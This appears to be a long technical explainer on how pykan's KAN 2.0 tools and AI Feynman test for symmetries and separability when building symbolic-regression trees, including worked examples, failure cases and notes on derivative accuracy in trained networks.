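*KAN 2.0* requires the derivative of the unit gradient with respect to every outside input to be zero. The pykan function `test_symmetry` computes these derivatives at each sample point. As in the package's Hessian test, it multiplies each one by the standard deviations of the two inputs involved and takes the median absolute value over the sample. The group passes if the largest of these medians is below a threshold, which is 0.001 by default in MetaBox's copy of the code. Reversals don't affect this test either, because the unit gradient is constant on each side of a sign change.

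For the group {x₁, x₃} in (x₁ + x₂)·x₃, the two components of the unit gradient change at rates of −0.354 and 0.354 per unit of x₂ at the point (1, 0, 1). With all inputs uniform on [−1, 1], scaling reduces the size of these rates to about 0.118, still more than a hundred times the threshold. *Interprebility 5* runs the function on (x₀ + x₁)·(x₂ + x₃)·(x₄ + x₅), where {x₀, x₁} and {x₂, x₃} pass. The group {x₀, x₂} fails because the ratio of the slope along x₀ to the slope along x₂ is (x₂ + x₃)/(x₀ + x₁), which changes with x₁ and x₃.

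V uses only first derivatives, which a trained network usually reproduces better than second derivatives. But it evaluates the network at recombined points, which can lie far from the training data when the inputs are correlated. pykan's version evaluates the network only at the sample points but needs second derivatives. In a network of rectified linear units, second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so every group would pass the test.

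Both versions are sensitive to the units of the inputs inside the group. Recording x₁ in a unit a thousand times larger makes its values run from −0.001 to 0.001 and the slope along it a thousand times steeper. The gradient over {x₁, x₃} then points almost exactly along x₁ nearly everywhere. In the worked example, V for this false group falls from 0.19 to less than a millionth. pykan's score falls to about 0.0007, which is below the threshold, so the group passes. Rescaling all the inputs to the same spread before the test corrects for this. Multiplying by the standard deviations doesn't, because the function has already computed the direction.

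### Testing a proposed quantity

A researcher who already has a guess for h can test it by comparing its gradient with that of the learned function, both taken with respect to the inputs in the group. If the guess is right, the two gradients should lie along the same line. The pykan function `test_symmetry_var` computes the absolute cosine of the angle between them at every sample point and suggests a symmetry if it exceeds 0.9 at more than 90 per cent of the points.

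*Interprebility 5* applies the test to a·√(1 + (b/c)²) with 100 random points between −1 and 1. All the points pass when the proposed quantity is b/c, and 20 per cent pass when it is b·c.

Some agreement with b·c is unavoidable. The gradient of b/c lies along (c, −b) and that of b·c along (c, b), so the cosine between them is |c² − b²|/(b² + c²). The cosine exceeds 0.9 wherever one input is less than about 0.23 times the other in size, which is 23 per cent of the square. A sample of 100 points should typically differ from that by about 4 percentage points, so the reported 20 per cent is what one would expect from a wrong guess.

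A cosine of 0.9 is a generous tolerance, since it allows an angle of 26 degrees. If the true quantity is x₁ + x₂ and the proposed one is x₁ + 2x₂, the cosine is 0.95 everywhere, so every point agrees with the wrong quantity. The function also returns the individual cosines, which are more informative than the percentage because they should all be very close to 1 for the right quantity. Moving along a curve of constant h also exposes the error. The points (1, 1) and (3, 0) have the same value of x₁ + 2x₂, but x₁ + x₂ is 2 at the first and 3 at the second.

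For two common families of quantities, no guess is necessary. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Divide-and-Reduce in Symbolic Regression*, read h directly from the ratio of the two slopes. Writing fᵢ for the slope along xᵢ, they use the following criteria:

- If f₁/f₂ is a constant c, the pair acts through c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, with c₁/c₂ = c.
- If (x₁·f₁)/(x₂·f₂) is a constant c, the pair acts through x₁^c₁ · x₂^c₂, again with c₁/c₂ = c.

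The ratio f₁/f₂ is 1 for x₁ + x₂ and ½ for x₁ + 2x₂, so it separates the two cases that the cosine threshold cannot distinguish. In the tutorial's example, (b·f_b)/(c·f_c) is −1, so the exponents are equal and opposite, and the combined quantity is b/c.

### Testing for sums on another scale

The slopes also reveal generalized separability. Suppose f = F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)). By the chain rule, f₁ = F′·g′(x₁) and f₂ = F′·h′(x₂), with F′ evaluated at the same sum in both. It cancels from the ratio:

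f₁/f₂ = g′(x₁)/h′(x₂).

The ratio is therefore multiplicatively separable.

To prove the converse, suppose f₁/f₂ = a(x₁)·b(x₂) on a rectangle where neither slope is zero. Let g be an integral of a, let h be an integral of 1/b, and let u = g(x₁) + h(x₂). The slopes of u are a(x₁) and 1/b(x₂), so their ratio is the same as for f. The gradients of f and u are therefore parallel everywhere, and f is constant along every curve of constant u. Because a and 1/b never change sign, g and h are monotonic, so each of these curves is in one piece. Hence f is a function of u alone, f = F(g(x₁) + h(x₂)).

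The proof shows how to find the scale on which the contributions add. For two velocities, the ratio of slopes is (1 − v₂²)/(1 − v₁²), so a = 1/(1 − v₁²) and b = 1 − v₂². Integrating a and 1/b gives artanh v₁ and artanh v₂, which physicists call rapidities. Rapidities add, and F = tanh converts their sum back to a velocity.

Udrescu and colleagues test the ratio by taking its logarithm, φ = ln|f₁/f₂|, which is a sum if the ratio is a product. Their score is

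S = φ₁₂² / (|φ₁₁·φ₂₂| + φ₁₂²),

where the subscripts denote derivatives of φ. It compares the interaction between the inputs with the curvature along each of them, and it runs from 0 to 1 whatever the units. If the median of S over the data is below 0.1, a value they chose by experiment, the program treats the function as separable in the generalized sense.

S is undefined for some very simple functions. For x₁ + x₂, the ratio of slopes is 1 everywhere, so φ is zero and S is 0/0. On a trained network, S is one small error divided by another and can take almost any value between 0 and 1. AI Feynman tests separately for plain sums and products of two inputs, which covers this example. But S is also 0/0 for eˣ¹ + x₂, because φ = x₁ has no curvature. The rectangle test can detect this function because it is an ordinary sum.

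The pykan function `test_general_separability` extends the idea to groups. For every pair of inputs from different groups, it forms the ratio of their slopes and applies the package's Hessian test for products to that ratio. In *Interprebility 5*, the function sin((x₀ + x₁)·(x₂ + x₃)·(x₄ + x₅)) fails the ordinary test for products but passes this one, because the slopes along x₀ and x₂ contain the same cosine, which cancels in the ratio and leaves (x₂ + x₃)/(x₀ + x₁).

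However, this check can pass when it shouldn't if the groups are proposed without being tested. For example, take f = x₁ + e^(x₂ + x₃) with the groups {x₁, x₂} and {x₃}. The slope along x₃ divided by the slope along x₁ is e^(x₂) · e^(x₃), and the slope along x₃ divided by the slope along x₂ is 1. Both ratios split into a function of {x₁, x₂} times a function of x₃, so the groups pass. But the ratio of the slopes along x₂ and x₁ also depends on x₃, so {x₁, x₂} isn't a module, and f can't have the form F(g(x₁, x₂) + h(x₃)). pykan never computes that ratio, because both inputs are in the same group. Testing each group for generalized symmetry first fixes this. If both groups are modules, f is a function of two numbers, and the two-variable proof applies.

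*KAN 2.0* states that all the tests rely on second derivatives, but the test for generalized separability requires third derivatives because it takes the Hessian of a quantity that already contains first derivatives. Deng and colleagues therefore assume a function with three continuous derivatives. The generalized separability test is the most sensitive to ripples in a trained network of all the tests used to build the tree.

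### Products with an added constant

The function x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ illustrates what the ratio test adds to the tests for sums and products. Its Hessian entry for the pair is 1, so it isn't a sum. It isn't a product either, because

f·f₁₂ − f₁·f₂ = (x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂) − (x₂ + 1)(x₁ + 1) = −1,

and this difference would have to be zero. But the ratio of the slopes is (x₂ + 1)/(x₁ + 1), which is multiplicatively separable. Integrating as in the proof gives g = ln(x₁ + 1) and h = ln(x₂ + 1) where both inputs are greater than −1. The sum of these is the logarithm of (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1), and F(u) = eᵘ − 1. So the function is a product minus one:

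x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1.

An added constant can't affect the ratio test, because taking the slopes removes it. Deng and colleagues object that AI Feynman's separability criteria don't naturally handle additive offsets. They are right about the rectangle tests for sums and products, which reject any product with a constant added to it. But the 2020 successor, *AI Feynman 2.0*, also has the ratio test. It applies that test only to functions of two variables, so with more inputs it has to find modules first. In (x₁ + x₂)·(x₃² + x₄²) + 5, for instance, it would have to replace x₁ + x₂ and x₃² + x₄² with one variable each before applying the test, whereas pykan can apply it to the two groups directly. The objection is therefore too strong if it means that these programs can't detect the structure at all.

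What the ratio test can't do is identify the structure as a product plus a constant. It gives the same verdict for a sum, a product, and the sine of either. Deng and colleagues use the same test for their most general case and acknowledge this limit. Their main addition is a narrower test that does identify the constant. If f = g(x₁)·h(x₂) + c, then f₁₂/f₁ = h′/h, which doesn't depend on x₁, and f₁₂/f₂ = g′/g, which doesn't depend on x₂. In the example, these quotients are 1/(x₂ + 1) and 1/(x₁ + 1). When both conditions hold, the four corners of a rectangle determine the constant. With f_LH for the value where x₁ is low and x₂ is high, and so on, their formula simplifies to

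c = (f_LL·f_HH − f_LH·f_HL) / (f_LL + f_HH − f_LH − f_HL).

For x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ with each input set to 0 and 1, the corner values are 0, 1, 1 and 3, so c = (0 − 1)/(3 − 2) = −1. For exclusive-or, the corner values are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so c = ½, which is the constant added when exclusive-or is written as a product plus a constant. The evidence for structure is that c stays the same from one rectangle to the next and for all values of any remaining inputs. A single rectangle is no evidence, because almost any four numbers produce some value of c.

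The denominator is the interaction over the rectangle, so when the interaction is weak, small errors at the corners cause large errors in c. Deng and colleagues computed values and derivatives from the true formulas in their idealised experiments, and approximated the derivatives with finite differences for noisy data. Their results therefore don't show how well the criterion works on the derivatives of a trained network.

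pykan's `bias` argument leaves the constant to the user. For example, x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ passes the test for products with a bias of 1 and fails with the default of 0. The methods work well together. The ratio test can show that a rescaled sum exists, the rectangle formula can estimate c, and the test for products with a bias of −c can confirm the result.

### Weak separability in economics

Economists have studied generalized symmetry since the 1940s under the name of weak separability. A utility function assigns a number to every combination of goods that a household might consume, with higher numbers for combinations it prefers. The ratio of the slopes along two goods, fᵢ/fⱼ, is the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of good j the household would give up for a little more of good i. A group of goods is weakly separable if this rate, for any two goods in the group, doesn't depend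 on the quantities of the goods outside it:

∂(fᵢ/fⱼ)/∂xₖ = 0 for i and j in the group and k outside it.

Economists call this the Leontief–Sono condition, after Wassily Leontief, who published it in 1947, and Masazo Sono, who derived it independently in Japan. If bread and butter form a weakly separable group, the rate at which a household would trade one for the other doesn't depend on how many train tickets it buys. The ratios between the slopes determine the direction of the gradient, apart from its sign, so the condition is equivalent to the gradient-direction test. Economists can infer from choices only which combinations a household prefers, and any increasing function F of a utility function describes the same preferences. Ratios suit them because the derivative of F cancels.

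The ratio form also avoids the problem with units. Changing the unit of x₁ multiplies f₁/f₃ by a constant, which becomes an added constant in ln|f₁/f₃| and disappears from the derivative with respect to x₂. For (x₁ + x₂)·x₃, this derivative is −1/(x₁ + x₂) whatever the unit of x₁, provided x₁ + x₂ is still the same physical quantity. However, the logarithm diverges where either slope is zero, whereas the unit gradient is undefined only where all the group's slopes are zero.

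When there are at least three groups, a stronger condition from the same literature can replace the ratio test. Under this condition, strong separability, the rate of substitution between any two goods, from the same group or different ones, doesn't depend on goods in any other group. Steven Goldman and Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1964 that, for three or more groups, this is equivalent to f = F(g + h + …), with one term for each group. In the tutorial's sine example, the ratio of the slopes along x₀ and x₂ is (x₂ + x₃)/(x₀ + x₁), which doesn't contain x₄ or x₅. Checking this requires only second derivatives of f, one order fewer than pykan's test. With two groups, there is no third group, so the condition requires only that both groups be modules. The function s² + s·x₃, with s = x₁ + x₂, meets that requirement but isn't a rescaled sum, so joining two groups still requires the ratio test.

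## Building the tree from repeated tests

A function of eight inputs has 246 groups of two to seven inputs, and any of them could be a module. The tree converter in pykan tests only a fraction of them. It starts with single inputs and tests only groups it can make by joining two pieces it already has.

The function `get_molecule` finds the groups in the following steps, and `get_tree_node` then labels them.

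1. Start with every input as a separate piece, in the order of the columns in the data.
2. Take the first remaining piece as the current module. Go through the other remaining pieces in order. For each one, test the union of the current module and that piece for generalized symmetry, and add the piece if the union passes.
3. At the end of the list, close the current module, remove its pieces from the list, and return to step 2. When no pieces remain, the pass is complete.
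4. Use the modules from this pass as the pieces for the next pass.
5. Stop when a pass produces a single module or merges nothing. If it merges nothing, join all the remaining pieces at the root.
6. Label each node according to how its branches combine.

The full set of inputs always has generalized symmetry, so pykan accepts it without calculating anything. This could hide a level of the tree. One of the test equations of Udrescu and colleagues gives the output voltage of a Wheatstone bridge, a circuit for measuring resistance:

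V₂ = (R₂/(R₁ + R₂) − Rₓ/(Rₓ + R₃))·V₁.

With the inputs in the order R₁, R₂, R₃, Rₓ, V₁, the first pass finds {R₁, R₂} and {R₃, Rₓ} and leaves V₁ on its own. The second pass joins the two pairs. If it also added V₁, the tree would no longer show that the four resistances combine before V₁ joins them. pykan therefore makes an exception to step 2 from the second pass on. If the current module contains at least two pieces and the next piece would complete the full set, pykan closes the module and leaves that piece for the next pass.

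pykan runs all the tests on the original function. It never calculates a module's value or trains a new network for the module, so an error in one module doesn't carry over into the function pykan tests next.

### The eight-variable example

The main example in *KAN 2.0* is a nested sum of squares:

f = ((x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²)² + ((x₅² + x₆²)² + (x₇² + x₈²)²)².

The first pass starts with x₁. The pair {x₁, x₂} passes because the ratio of its slopes is x₁/x₂, whatever the other inputs are. The group {x₁, x₂, x₃} fails because the ratio of the slopes along x₁ and x₃ is

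x₁(x₁² + x₂²) / (x₃(x₃² + x₄²)),

which depends on x₄. The other five inputs fail in the same way, so pykan closes {x₁, x₂} after seven tests. It then starts again from x₃ with the six inputs that remain. The whole run is:

```
start    x1  x2  x3  x4  x5  x6  x7  x8
pass 1   {x1,x2}  {x3,x4}  {x5,x6}  {x7,x8}     16 tests
pass 2   {x1,x2,x3,x4}  {x5,x6,x7,x8}            4 tests
pass 3   {x1,x2,x3,x4,x5,x6,x7,x8}               accepted without a test
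```

The example output in MetaBox's documentation has the same four levels. The group {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄} is a module from the start, but the first pass can't reach it without going through {x₁, x₂, x₃} or {x₁, x₂, x₄}, neither of which is a module. The second pass can reach it because that pass treats {x₃, x₄} as a single piece.

### Labelling the nodes

For every node with at least two branches, pykan tests whether the branches are separable in the generalized sense, and labels the node "GS" if they are. At the root, it also runs the tests for plain sums and products, and replaces "GS" with "Add" or "Mul" if one succeeds. In the default drawing style, slanted blue lines mark a separable node, and a red plus sign or asterisk at the root marks a sum or a product. A rectangle means no test succeeded. A vertical line marks a piece that passes through a level unchanged, like V₁ in the Wheatstone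 bridge.

Inner nodes never get the labels "Add" or "Mul" because the value of an inner module is fixed only up to a one-variable transformation. For positive inputs, x₁·x₂ and ln x₁ + ln x₂ describe the same module, as do x₁ + x₂ and eˣ¹·eˣ². Whether a module is "GS" does not depend on this transformation, so inner nodes can have that label. The value at the root is f itself, so "Add" and "Mul" are distinct there. In the eight-variable example, all six inner modules are "GS" and the root is "Add".

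Any two inputs meet at exactly one node, where pykan compares their slopes. Labelling a tree with n inputs therefore takes n(n − 1)/2 ratio tests, whatever the tree's shape. For eight inputs, that is 28 tests, more than the 20 symmetry tests used to find the tree. Because each ratio test also needs third derivatives, `plot_tree`, the function that draws the tree, has an option to skip the labels.

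`plot_tree` can mislabel the root even when the formula is exact. Its separability threshold is 0.1, ten times looser than the default of the separate tests, and if the tests for sums and products both succeed, "Mul" overwrites "Add". For example, x₁ + x₂ + 5, with both inputs uniform on [−1, 1], passes the test for sums exactly. Its log-Hessian entry for the pair is −1/(x₁ + x₂ + 5)², which has a median size of about 0.04, or 0.013 after scaling. This is below 0.1, so pykan labels the sum as a product. Passing a threshold of 0.01 to `plot_tree` gives the right label here, but a larger constant would bring the error back.

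### The order of the inputs

The exception for the last piece doesn't apply in the first pass. This correctly keeps the tree for x₁·x₂·x₃·x₄ flat instead of separating x₄ from the other three, but it also flattens some functions that have more structure. For (x₁ + x₂)·x₃, the pair {x₁, x₂} passes, and pykan then adds x₃ because the full set always passes. The result is a single rectangle with three leaves. If x₃ comes first in the data, it can't join x₁ or x₂ alone, so {x₁, x₂} forms a separate pair and the tree is correct. The example sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²) in *KAN 2.0* avoids the problem because its pair comes last.

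A related problem affects modules that don't contain all the inputs. Udrescu and colleagues' equations include the voltage across four resistors in parallel:

V = I₀·cos(ωt) / (1/R₁ + 1/R₂ + 1/R₃ + 1/R₄).

Suppose the columns are in the order R₁, R₂, R₃, R₄, I₀, ω, t. The first pass adds the resistances to a group one by one. It then adds I₀, because the resistances and I₀ act only through their combined factor in the product. The tree shows one rectangle with five leaves, joined to the pair {ω, t}. The four resistances also form a module on their own, but pykan records only the final group, not the smaller modules within it. If I₀ comes first, the resistances get their own node.

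Both results follow from the steps of the algorithm and don't depend on noise or training. A simple remedy is to run the converter several times with the inputs in different orders. Every group smaller than the full set has passed the symmetry test by itself, so one can collect the groups from all the runs, although some may overlap.

### Modules of three inputs that contain no pair

Some modules don't appear in any order. Consider

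f = (x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃)·x₄.

Its first three inputs act through one number, e = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃. The slopes along them are (x₂ + x₃)·x₄, (x₁ + x₃)·x₄ and (x₁ + x₂)·x₄, so x₄ can't change the direction of this part of the gradient, and {x₁, x₂, x₃} is a module. But no pair of inputs passes:

- The three pairs inside the module fail just as they do in e alone, because the ratio of their slopes depends on the third input.
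- For {x₁, x₄}, the ratio is (x₂ + x₃)·x₄/e, which depends on x₂ and x₃. The pairs {x₂, x₄} and {x₃, x₄} fail in the same way.

All six tests in the first pass therefore fail, and pykan joins the four inputs at the root. It never tests {x₁, x₂, x₃}, because it would have to start from a pair that had already merged. *KAN 2.0* describes the procedure as finding the maximal hierarchy of modules, with groups from two inputs up to all n, but an algorithm that adds one piece at a time can't guarantee finding it. The same failure can occur at higher levels, where three modules may combine into a larger one although no two of them do.

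AI Feynman 2.0 would find this module because it scores every group of up to three inputs directly. Udrescu and colleagues chose this limit to save time, since the number of possible groups doubles with each additional input. As a result, the method can still miss larger groups. For example, the sum of all six pairwise products of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ contains no smaller module. If a function combines this sum with x₅ in a way that isn't separable, AI Feynman 2.0 misses the group of four.

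In the example with e, pykan's test for products, `detect_separability`, would also find both groups, because the log-Hessian of f has one block for {x₁, x₂, x₃} and another for x₄. But `get_molecule` doesn't call that function, and `get_tree_node` tests only the groups that `get_molecule` supplies. For e² + e·x₄, which isn't separable on any scale, only a symmetry test on x₁, x₂ and x₃ together works.

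Such modules can be found without trying every group. If the ratio of the slopes along x₁ and x₂ depends on x₃, every module that contains x₁ and x₂ must also contain x₃. The search therefore starts from a pair, adds every input that affects the ratio of its slopes, and repeats this for the enlarged group until no outside input affects any ratio of slopes within it. The result is the smallest module that contains the pair. In the example, starting from {x₁, x₂} adds x₃ and then stops, because x₄ affects none of the ratios. Starting from {x₁, x₄} gives all four inputs.

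There are only n(n − 1)/2 pairs to start from, and the gradient and the Hessian at each sample point are enough for all of them, because

∂(fᵢ/fⱼ)/∂xₖ = (fᵢₖ·fⱼ − fᵢ·fⱼₖ) / fⱼ².

When this search runs on a trained network, a single false dependence adds an input that doesn't belong in the module. That input's ratios may then bring in others, and the module can grow until it contains every input.

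### When several trees fit the same function

The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ has four modules of two or three inputs: {x₁, x₂}, {x₃, x₄}, {x₁, x₃, x₄} and {x₂, x₃, x₄}. No tree can contain all of them, because {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃, x₄} share x₁ but neither contains the other. Three trees with two branches at every node are equally correct:

- (x₁ + x₂) + x₃x₄
- x₁ + (x₂ + x₃x₄)
- x₂ + (x₁ + x₃x₄)

They differ only in where the brackets go. The economist W. M. Gorman proved in 1968 that this is the only kind of ambiguity there is. He was studying weakly separable groups of goods, the economists' version of modules. Suppose that modules A and B overlap, and that each has inputs that the other lacks. Gorman's theorem states that the inputs only in A, the shared inputs and the inputs only in B are then three modules, and that f depends on them only through a sum:

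f = F(g₁(only in A) + g₂(shared) + g₃(only in B), all other inputs).

The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that each input has a connected range, and that the parts don't lose their influence at particular values of the other inputs. A smooth function on a box meets these conditions if none of its partial derivatives is zero anywhere on the box.

For three single inputs, the proof takes only a few lines. If {x₁, x₂} is a module, f₁/f₂ doesn't depend on x₃, so f₁₃/f₁ = f₂₃/f₂. If {x₂, x₃} is a module, f₂/f₃ doesn't depend on x₁, so f₁₂/f₂ = f₁₃/f₃. Dividing the first equation by f₃ and the second by f₁ gives

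f₁₂/(f₁f₂) = f₁₃/(f₁f₃) = f₂₃/(f₂f₃).

Multiplying the outer two terms by f₂ gives f₁₂/f₁ = f₂₃/f₃, so f₁/f₃ doesn't depend on x₂ and {x₁, x₃} is also a module. The ratio of any two slopes now doesn't depend on the third input. This is the condition for strong separability, and Goldman and Uzawa's result gives f = F(g₁ + g₂ + g₃).

The theorem leads to a canonical tree, which doesn't depend on the order of the inputs or on any other choice. It contains only the modules that don't partly overlap another module. Any two of these are either nested or share no inputs, so they fit into one tree. Where modules do partly overlap, their parts add on some scale, and the tree shows those parts as branches of one node. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄, the tree keeps only one module of two or three inputs, {x₃, x₄}, and the root branches into x₁, x₂ and {x₃, x₄}. The tree can be built from the smallest modules for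 each pair by replacing partly overlapping modules with their union until none remain.

pykan doesn't build the canonical tree. Following its steps for all 24 orders of the four inputs gives these results:

| Tree for x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄ | Orders |
|---|---|
| {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, joined at the root | 16 |
| All four inputs joined at the root | 4 |
| A flat group of three, joined to x₁ or x₂ | 4 |

The tree in the first row is correct and is one of the three ways to place the brackets. The other two rows omit the pair {x₃, x₄}, the only module that belongs in every tree.

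The flat tree also gets a wrong label. pykan produces this tree for x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄, for instance, where the product comes first. The slopes are x₂, x₁, 1 and 1, and the ratio of any two is a product of one-variable functions. pykan therefore labels the root "GS", which would mean that f = F(g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₃(x₃) + g₄(x₄)). Under this strong separability, the ratio of the slopes along x₁ and x₃ could depend only on those two inputs, but here it is x₂. For three or more branches, ratios that split into factors are therefore not enough to establish strong separability.

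Sums of larger pieces show the opposite problem. The function x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ is a sum of three products, so its canonical tree has three branches at the root. In the second pass, pykan joins the first two pairs and leaves the third for the next pass. This adds a level to the tree that depends only on the order of the columns. When pykan draws nested separable nodes, the nesting may therefore be an arbitrary grouping. One can check this at an inner "GS" node by testing whether one of its branches and the node's sibling also form a module.

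### Inputs that belong to two parts

A tree gives each input one leaf, so it can't represent an input that belongs to two parts of a function. An input can appear twice in a formula without causing this problem if the formula can be rewritten so that the input appears once. For example, x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ equals x₂·(x₁ + x₃), and pykan finds the pair {x₁, x₃} even though their columns aren't adjacent.

Squaring x₂ in one of the terms changes this. For f = x₁x₂ + x₂²x₃, the slopes are

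f₁ = x₂, f₂ = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, f₃ = x₂².

The ratio f₁/f₃ is 1/x₂, so {x₁, x₃} is no longer a module. The pair {x₁, x₂} fails because f₁/f₂ depends on x₃, and {x₂, x₃} fails because f₂/f₃ depends on x₁. The tree is a single rectangle with three leaves, the same as the one for x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃.

The Hessian still distinguishes the two functions. For x₁x₂ + x₂²x₃, the entry for x₁ and x₃ is zero everywhere, because the two inputs affect f independently once x₂ is fixed. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃, the same entry is 1. The table of interaction scores is therefore useful alongside the tree, especially when the tree is flat.

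Deng and colleagues use this kind of independence to split functions with shared inputs. They apply the rectangle test to x₁ and x₃ and let x₂ take any value:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f(x₁, x₂, c₃) + f(c₁, x₂, x₃) − f(c₁, x₂, c₃),

where c₁ and c₃ are constants. If this holds everywhere, f is a sum of a function of x₁ and x₂ and a function of x₂ and x₃. With both constants at zero, the equation gives x₁x₂ and x₂²x₃ for the example.

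The two parts aren't unique, because adding x₂³ to one and subtracting it from the other doesn't change f. Deng and colleagues fix the choice by making the first part zero at x₁ = c₁. They also prove that a split gives no definite answer if one part has no input of its own. For example, any function of x₁ and x₂ can be written as g(x₁, x₂) + h(x₂) in infinitely many ways, because h can be anything. Their criterion therefore requires each part to have at least one input that the other lacks.

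### Building upward and splitting downward

Deng and colleagues distinguish bottom-up composition, which merges inputs, from top-down separation, which starts by splitting the whole function at the root. pykan finds its groups entirely from the bottom up. Each approach can miss structure that the other finds. A single test for products is enough to split e·x₄ at the root, although no pair of its inputs can be merged. The function s² + s·x₃, with s = x₁ + x₂, isn't separable at the root on any scale, so top-down separation can't split it, but bottom-up composition can easily merge x₁ and x₂.

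Splitting also has to deal with the function F in a rescaled sum. In the eight-variable example, the Hessian test splits the root into two groups of four. The part for the first four inputs is

((x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)²)²,

up to an added constant. This is neither a sum nor a product. The ratio test shows that it is a rescaled sum, but to reach a plain sum, one must undo the outer square, and the unknown constant makes this harder. Building upward avoids the problem because F cancels from the direction of the gradient.

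Deng and colleagues handle several common outer functions separately. If f is the logarithm of a sum, they take its exponential and test again, and if f is an exponential, they take its logarithm and test again. For a sine or cosine of u, they test fᵢ·fⱼ/(1 − f²). The slopes fᵢ and fⱼ each contain the derivative of the outer function, and the square of that derivative is 1 − f², so dividing by 1 − f² leaves the product of the slopes of u. They don't have separate rules for some combinations with constants, such as c·log(g + h).

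The number of tests also depends on the direction and on how thorough the search is:

| Search | 4 inputs | 8 inputs | 20 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward, adding one piece at a time (pykan), upper limit for all passes | 10 | 84 | 1,330 |
| Upward, every group of two or three (AI Feynman 2.0), per round | 10 | 84 | 1,330 |
| Upward, every group smaller than the full set | 10 | 246 | 1,048,554 |
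| Downward, every division into two groups, per round | 7 | 127 | 524,287 |
| Downward, every pair of inputs, per round | 6 | 28 | 190 |

A pass in pykan that starts with m pieces needs at most m(m − 1)/2 tests, and every pass except the last reduces the number of pieces by at least one. Adding up the limits for m = 2 to n gives (n³ − n)/6. This happens to equal the number of groups of two or three inputs, which is why the first two rows agree. Most runs need far fewer tests than the limit. The eight-variable example, for instance, needed 20. AI Feynman 2.0 repeats its search after every simplification, but with fewer inputs each time.

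Testing pairs is enough to split a plain sum or product, and Deng and colleagues prove the rule for combining the results. If x₁ and x₂ each separate additively from x₃, then f is a function of x₁ and x₂ plus a function of x₃. The same holds for products and for groups of inputs. The Hessian test gets all the pairs from one table, so splitting downward is fast and complete for sums and products. Joins that aren't separable have no such shortcut and have to be found through the modules below them.

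A program that can go in both directions has to choose between them at each step. Udrescu and colleagues score every candidate by how far f differs from the value its proposed structure predicts. The program then follows only the most accurate candidate, and they report that its runtime grows roughly linearly with the number of inputs. This describes the number of steps, since each step removes or divides inputs, but the number of groups and divisions to score within a step grows much faster, as the table shows.

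Following one candidate also lets an early mistake affect everything after it. Deng and colleagues instead apply every decomposition that passes its test, one after another, until no part can be divided further, so the result depends on each threshold rather than on a comparison between candidates. The same is true of pykan, which accepts the first union that passes, even if a later one would fit better, and never reconsiders it.

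## How a tree goes wrong and how to check it

A single wrong test result can put an error in the tree, and pykan never corrects it. Some errors come from the search, which can miss modules because of the order of the columns. The rest come from the numbers that the tests use, and these errors can hide real structure or add false structure to the tree.

### Derivatives that training doesn't control

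Training usually compares only a network's values with the data, but the tests use its second and third derivatives, which can be far off even when the values are accurate. *KAN 2.0* illustrates this by adding a ripple, ε·sin(x/ε), to a function. The ripple changes the slope by cos(x/ε), which reaches 1 however small ε is, and the second derivative by −sin(x/ε)/ε. With ε = 0.01, the values change by at most 0.01, but the second derivative changes by up to 100 and the third by up to 10,000.

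A ripple along one input affects only the diagonal of the Hessian, so it can't create a false interaction. But the first layer of an MLP mixes the inputs, so its ripples can run along combinations of them. Suppose a network has learned x₁ + x₂ + a·sin(10(x₁ + x₂)) instead of x₁ + x₂, with both inputs uniform on [−1, 1]. The ripple has about three waves along each input, and its Hessian entry for the pair is −100a·sin(10(x₁ + x₂)). After pykan takes the median and scales it, the score is about 24a. An amplitude of 0.0004 is enough to reach the default threshold of 0.01. That is about 0.05 per cent of the typical size of x₁ + x₂, which is within the range of validation errors in the first AI Feynman experiments. *KAN 2.0* considers extreme ripples unlikely in practice, but a mild one can make the test miss a sum.

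Koyamada (2026), in *A derivative-fidelity failure mode in physics-informed neural networks*, measured how large such errors are in trained networks. He fitted MLPs with three hidden layers of 64 neurons to the values of eˣ on [−2, 2] and sin x on [−2π, 2π], then compared their second derivatives with the true ones:

| Function, activation, training points | RMS error in values | RMS error in second derivative | Largest error in second derivative |
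|---|---|---|---|
| eˣ, tanh, 128 | 0.0050 | 0.85 | 6.9 |
| eˣ, tanh, 256 | 0.0034 | 1.27 | 10.7 |
| eˣ, sine | 0.0045 | 0.58 | 3.9 |
| sin x, sine | 0.0021 | 0.023 | 0.12 |

Since eˣ is its own second derivative, the columns are comparable. In the first row, the error in the second derivative is about 170 times the error in the values. Doubling the number of training points reduced the error in the values but increased the error in the second derivative.

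The largest errors for eˣ were close to x = 2, at the edge of the data. Taking the median, as pykan does, would remove much of the effect of errors at so few points, and one can also leave points near the edges out of the sample. The study is small and tested functions of one input, which have no interactions, so it provides no direct evidence about off-diagonal entries.

A typical sign of this problem is that the Hessian test rejects a split that rectangles with long sides support. In the ripple example, the four corners can contribute an error of at most 4a, or 0.0016. One can also replace the Hessian entry with an estimate from a small rectangle around each sample point:

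[f(x₁+h, x₂+h) − f(x₁+h, x₂−h) − f(x₁−h, x₂+h) + f(x₁−h, x₂−h)] / 4h².

The ripple changes this estimate by at most a/h². With h = 0.3, the scaled error is below 0.002, and the sum passes again. A larger h suppresses more of the ripple but also blurs real interactions that vary over short distances.

### Training on derivatives as well as values

Sobolev training adds the error in the derivatives to the quantity that training minimises. In its simplest form, this quantity is

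average of (f̂ − f)² + λ·|∇f̂ − ∇f|²,

where f̂ is the network, f the target, and λ the weight of the gradient error. *Enhancing approximation abilities of neural networks by training derivatives* (2017) reports that for some low-dimensional functions, fitting derivatives brought the errors close to the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic. Complete gradients aren't always necessary. In *DeepLight* (2026), which models how light travels through tissue, one direction of the derivative per training image was enough to improve both the derivatives and the predictions on new data.

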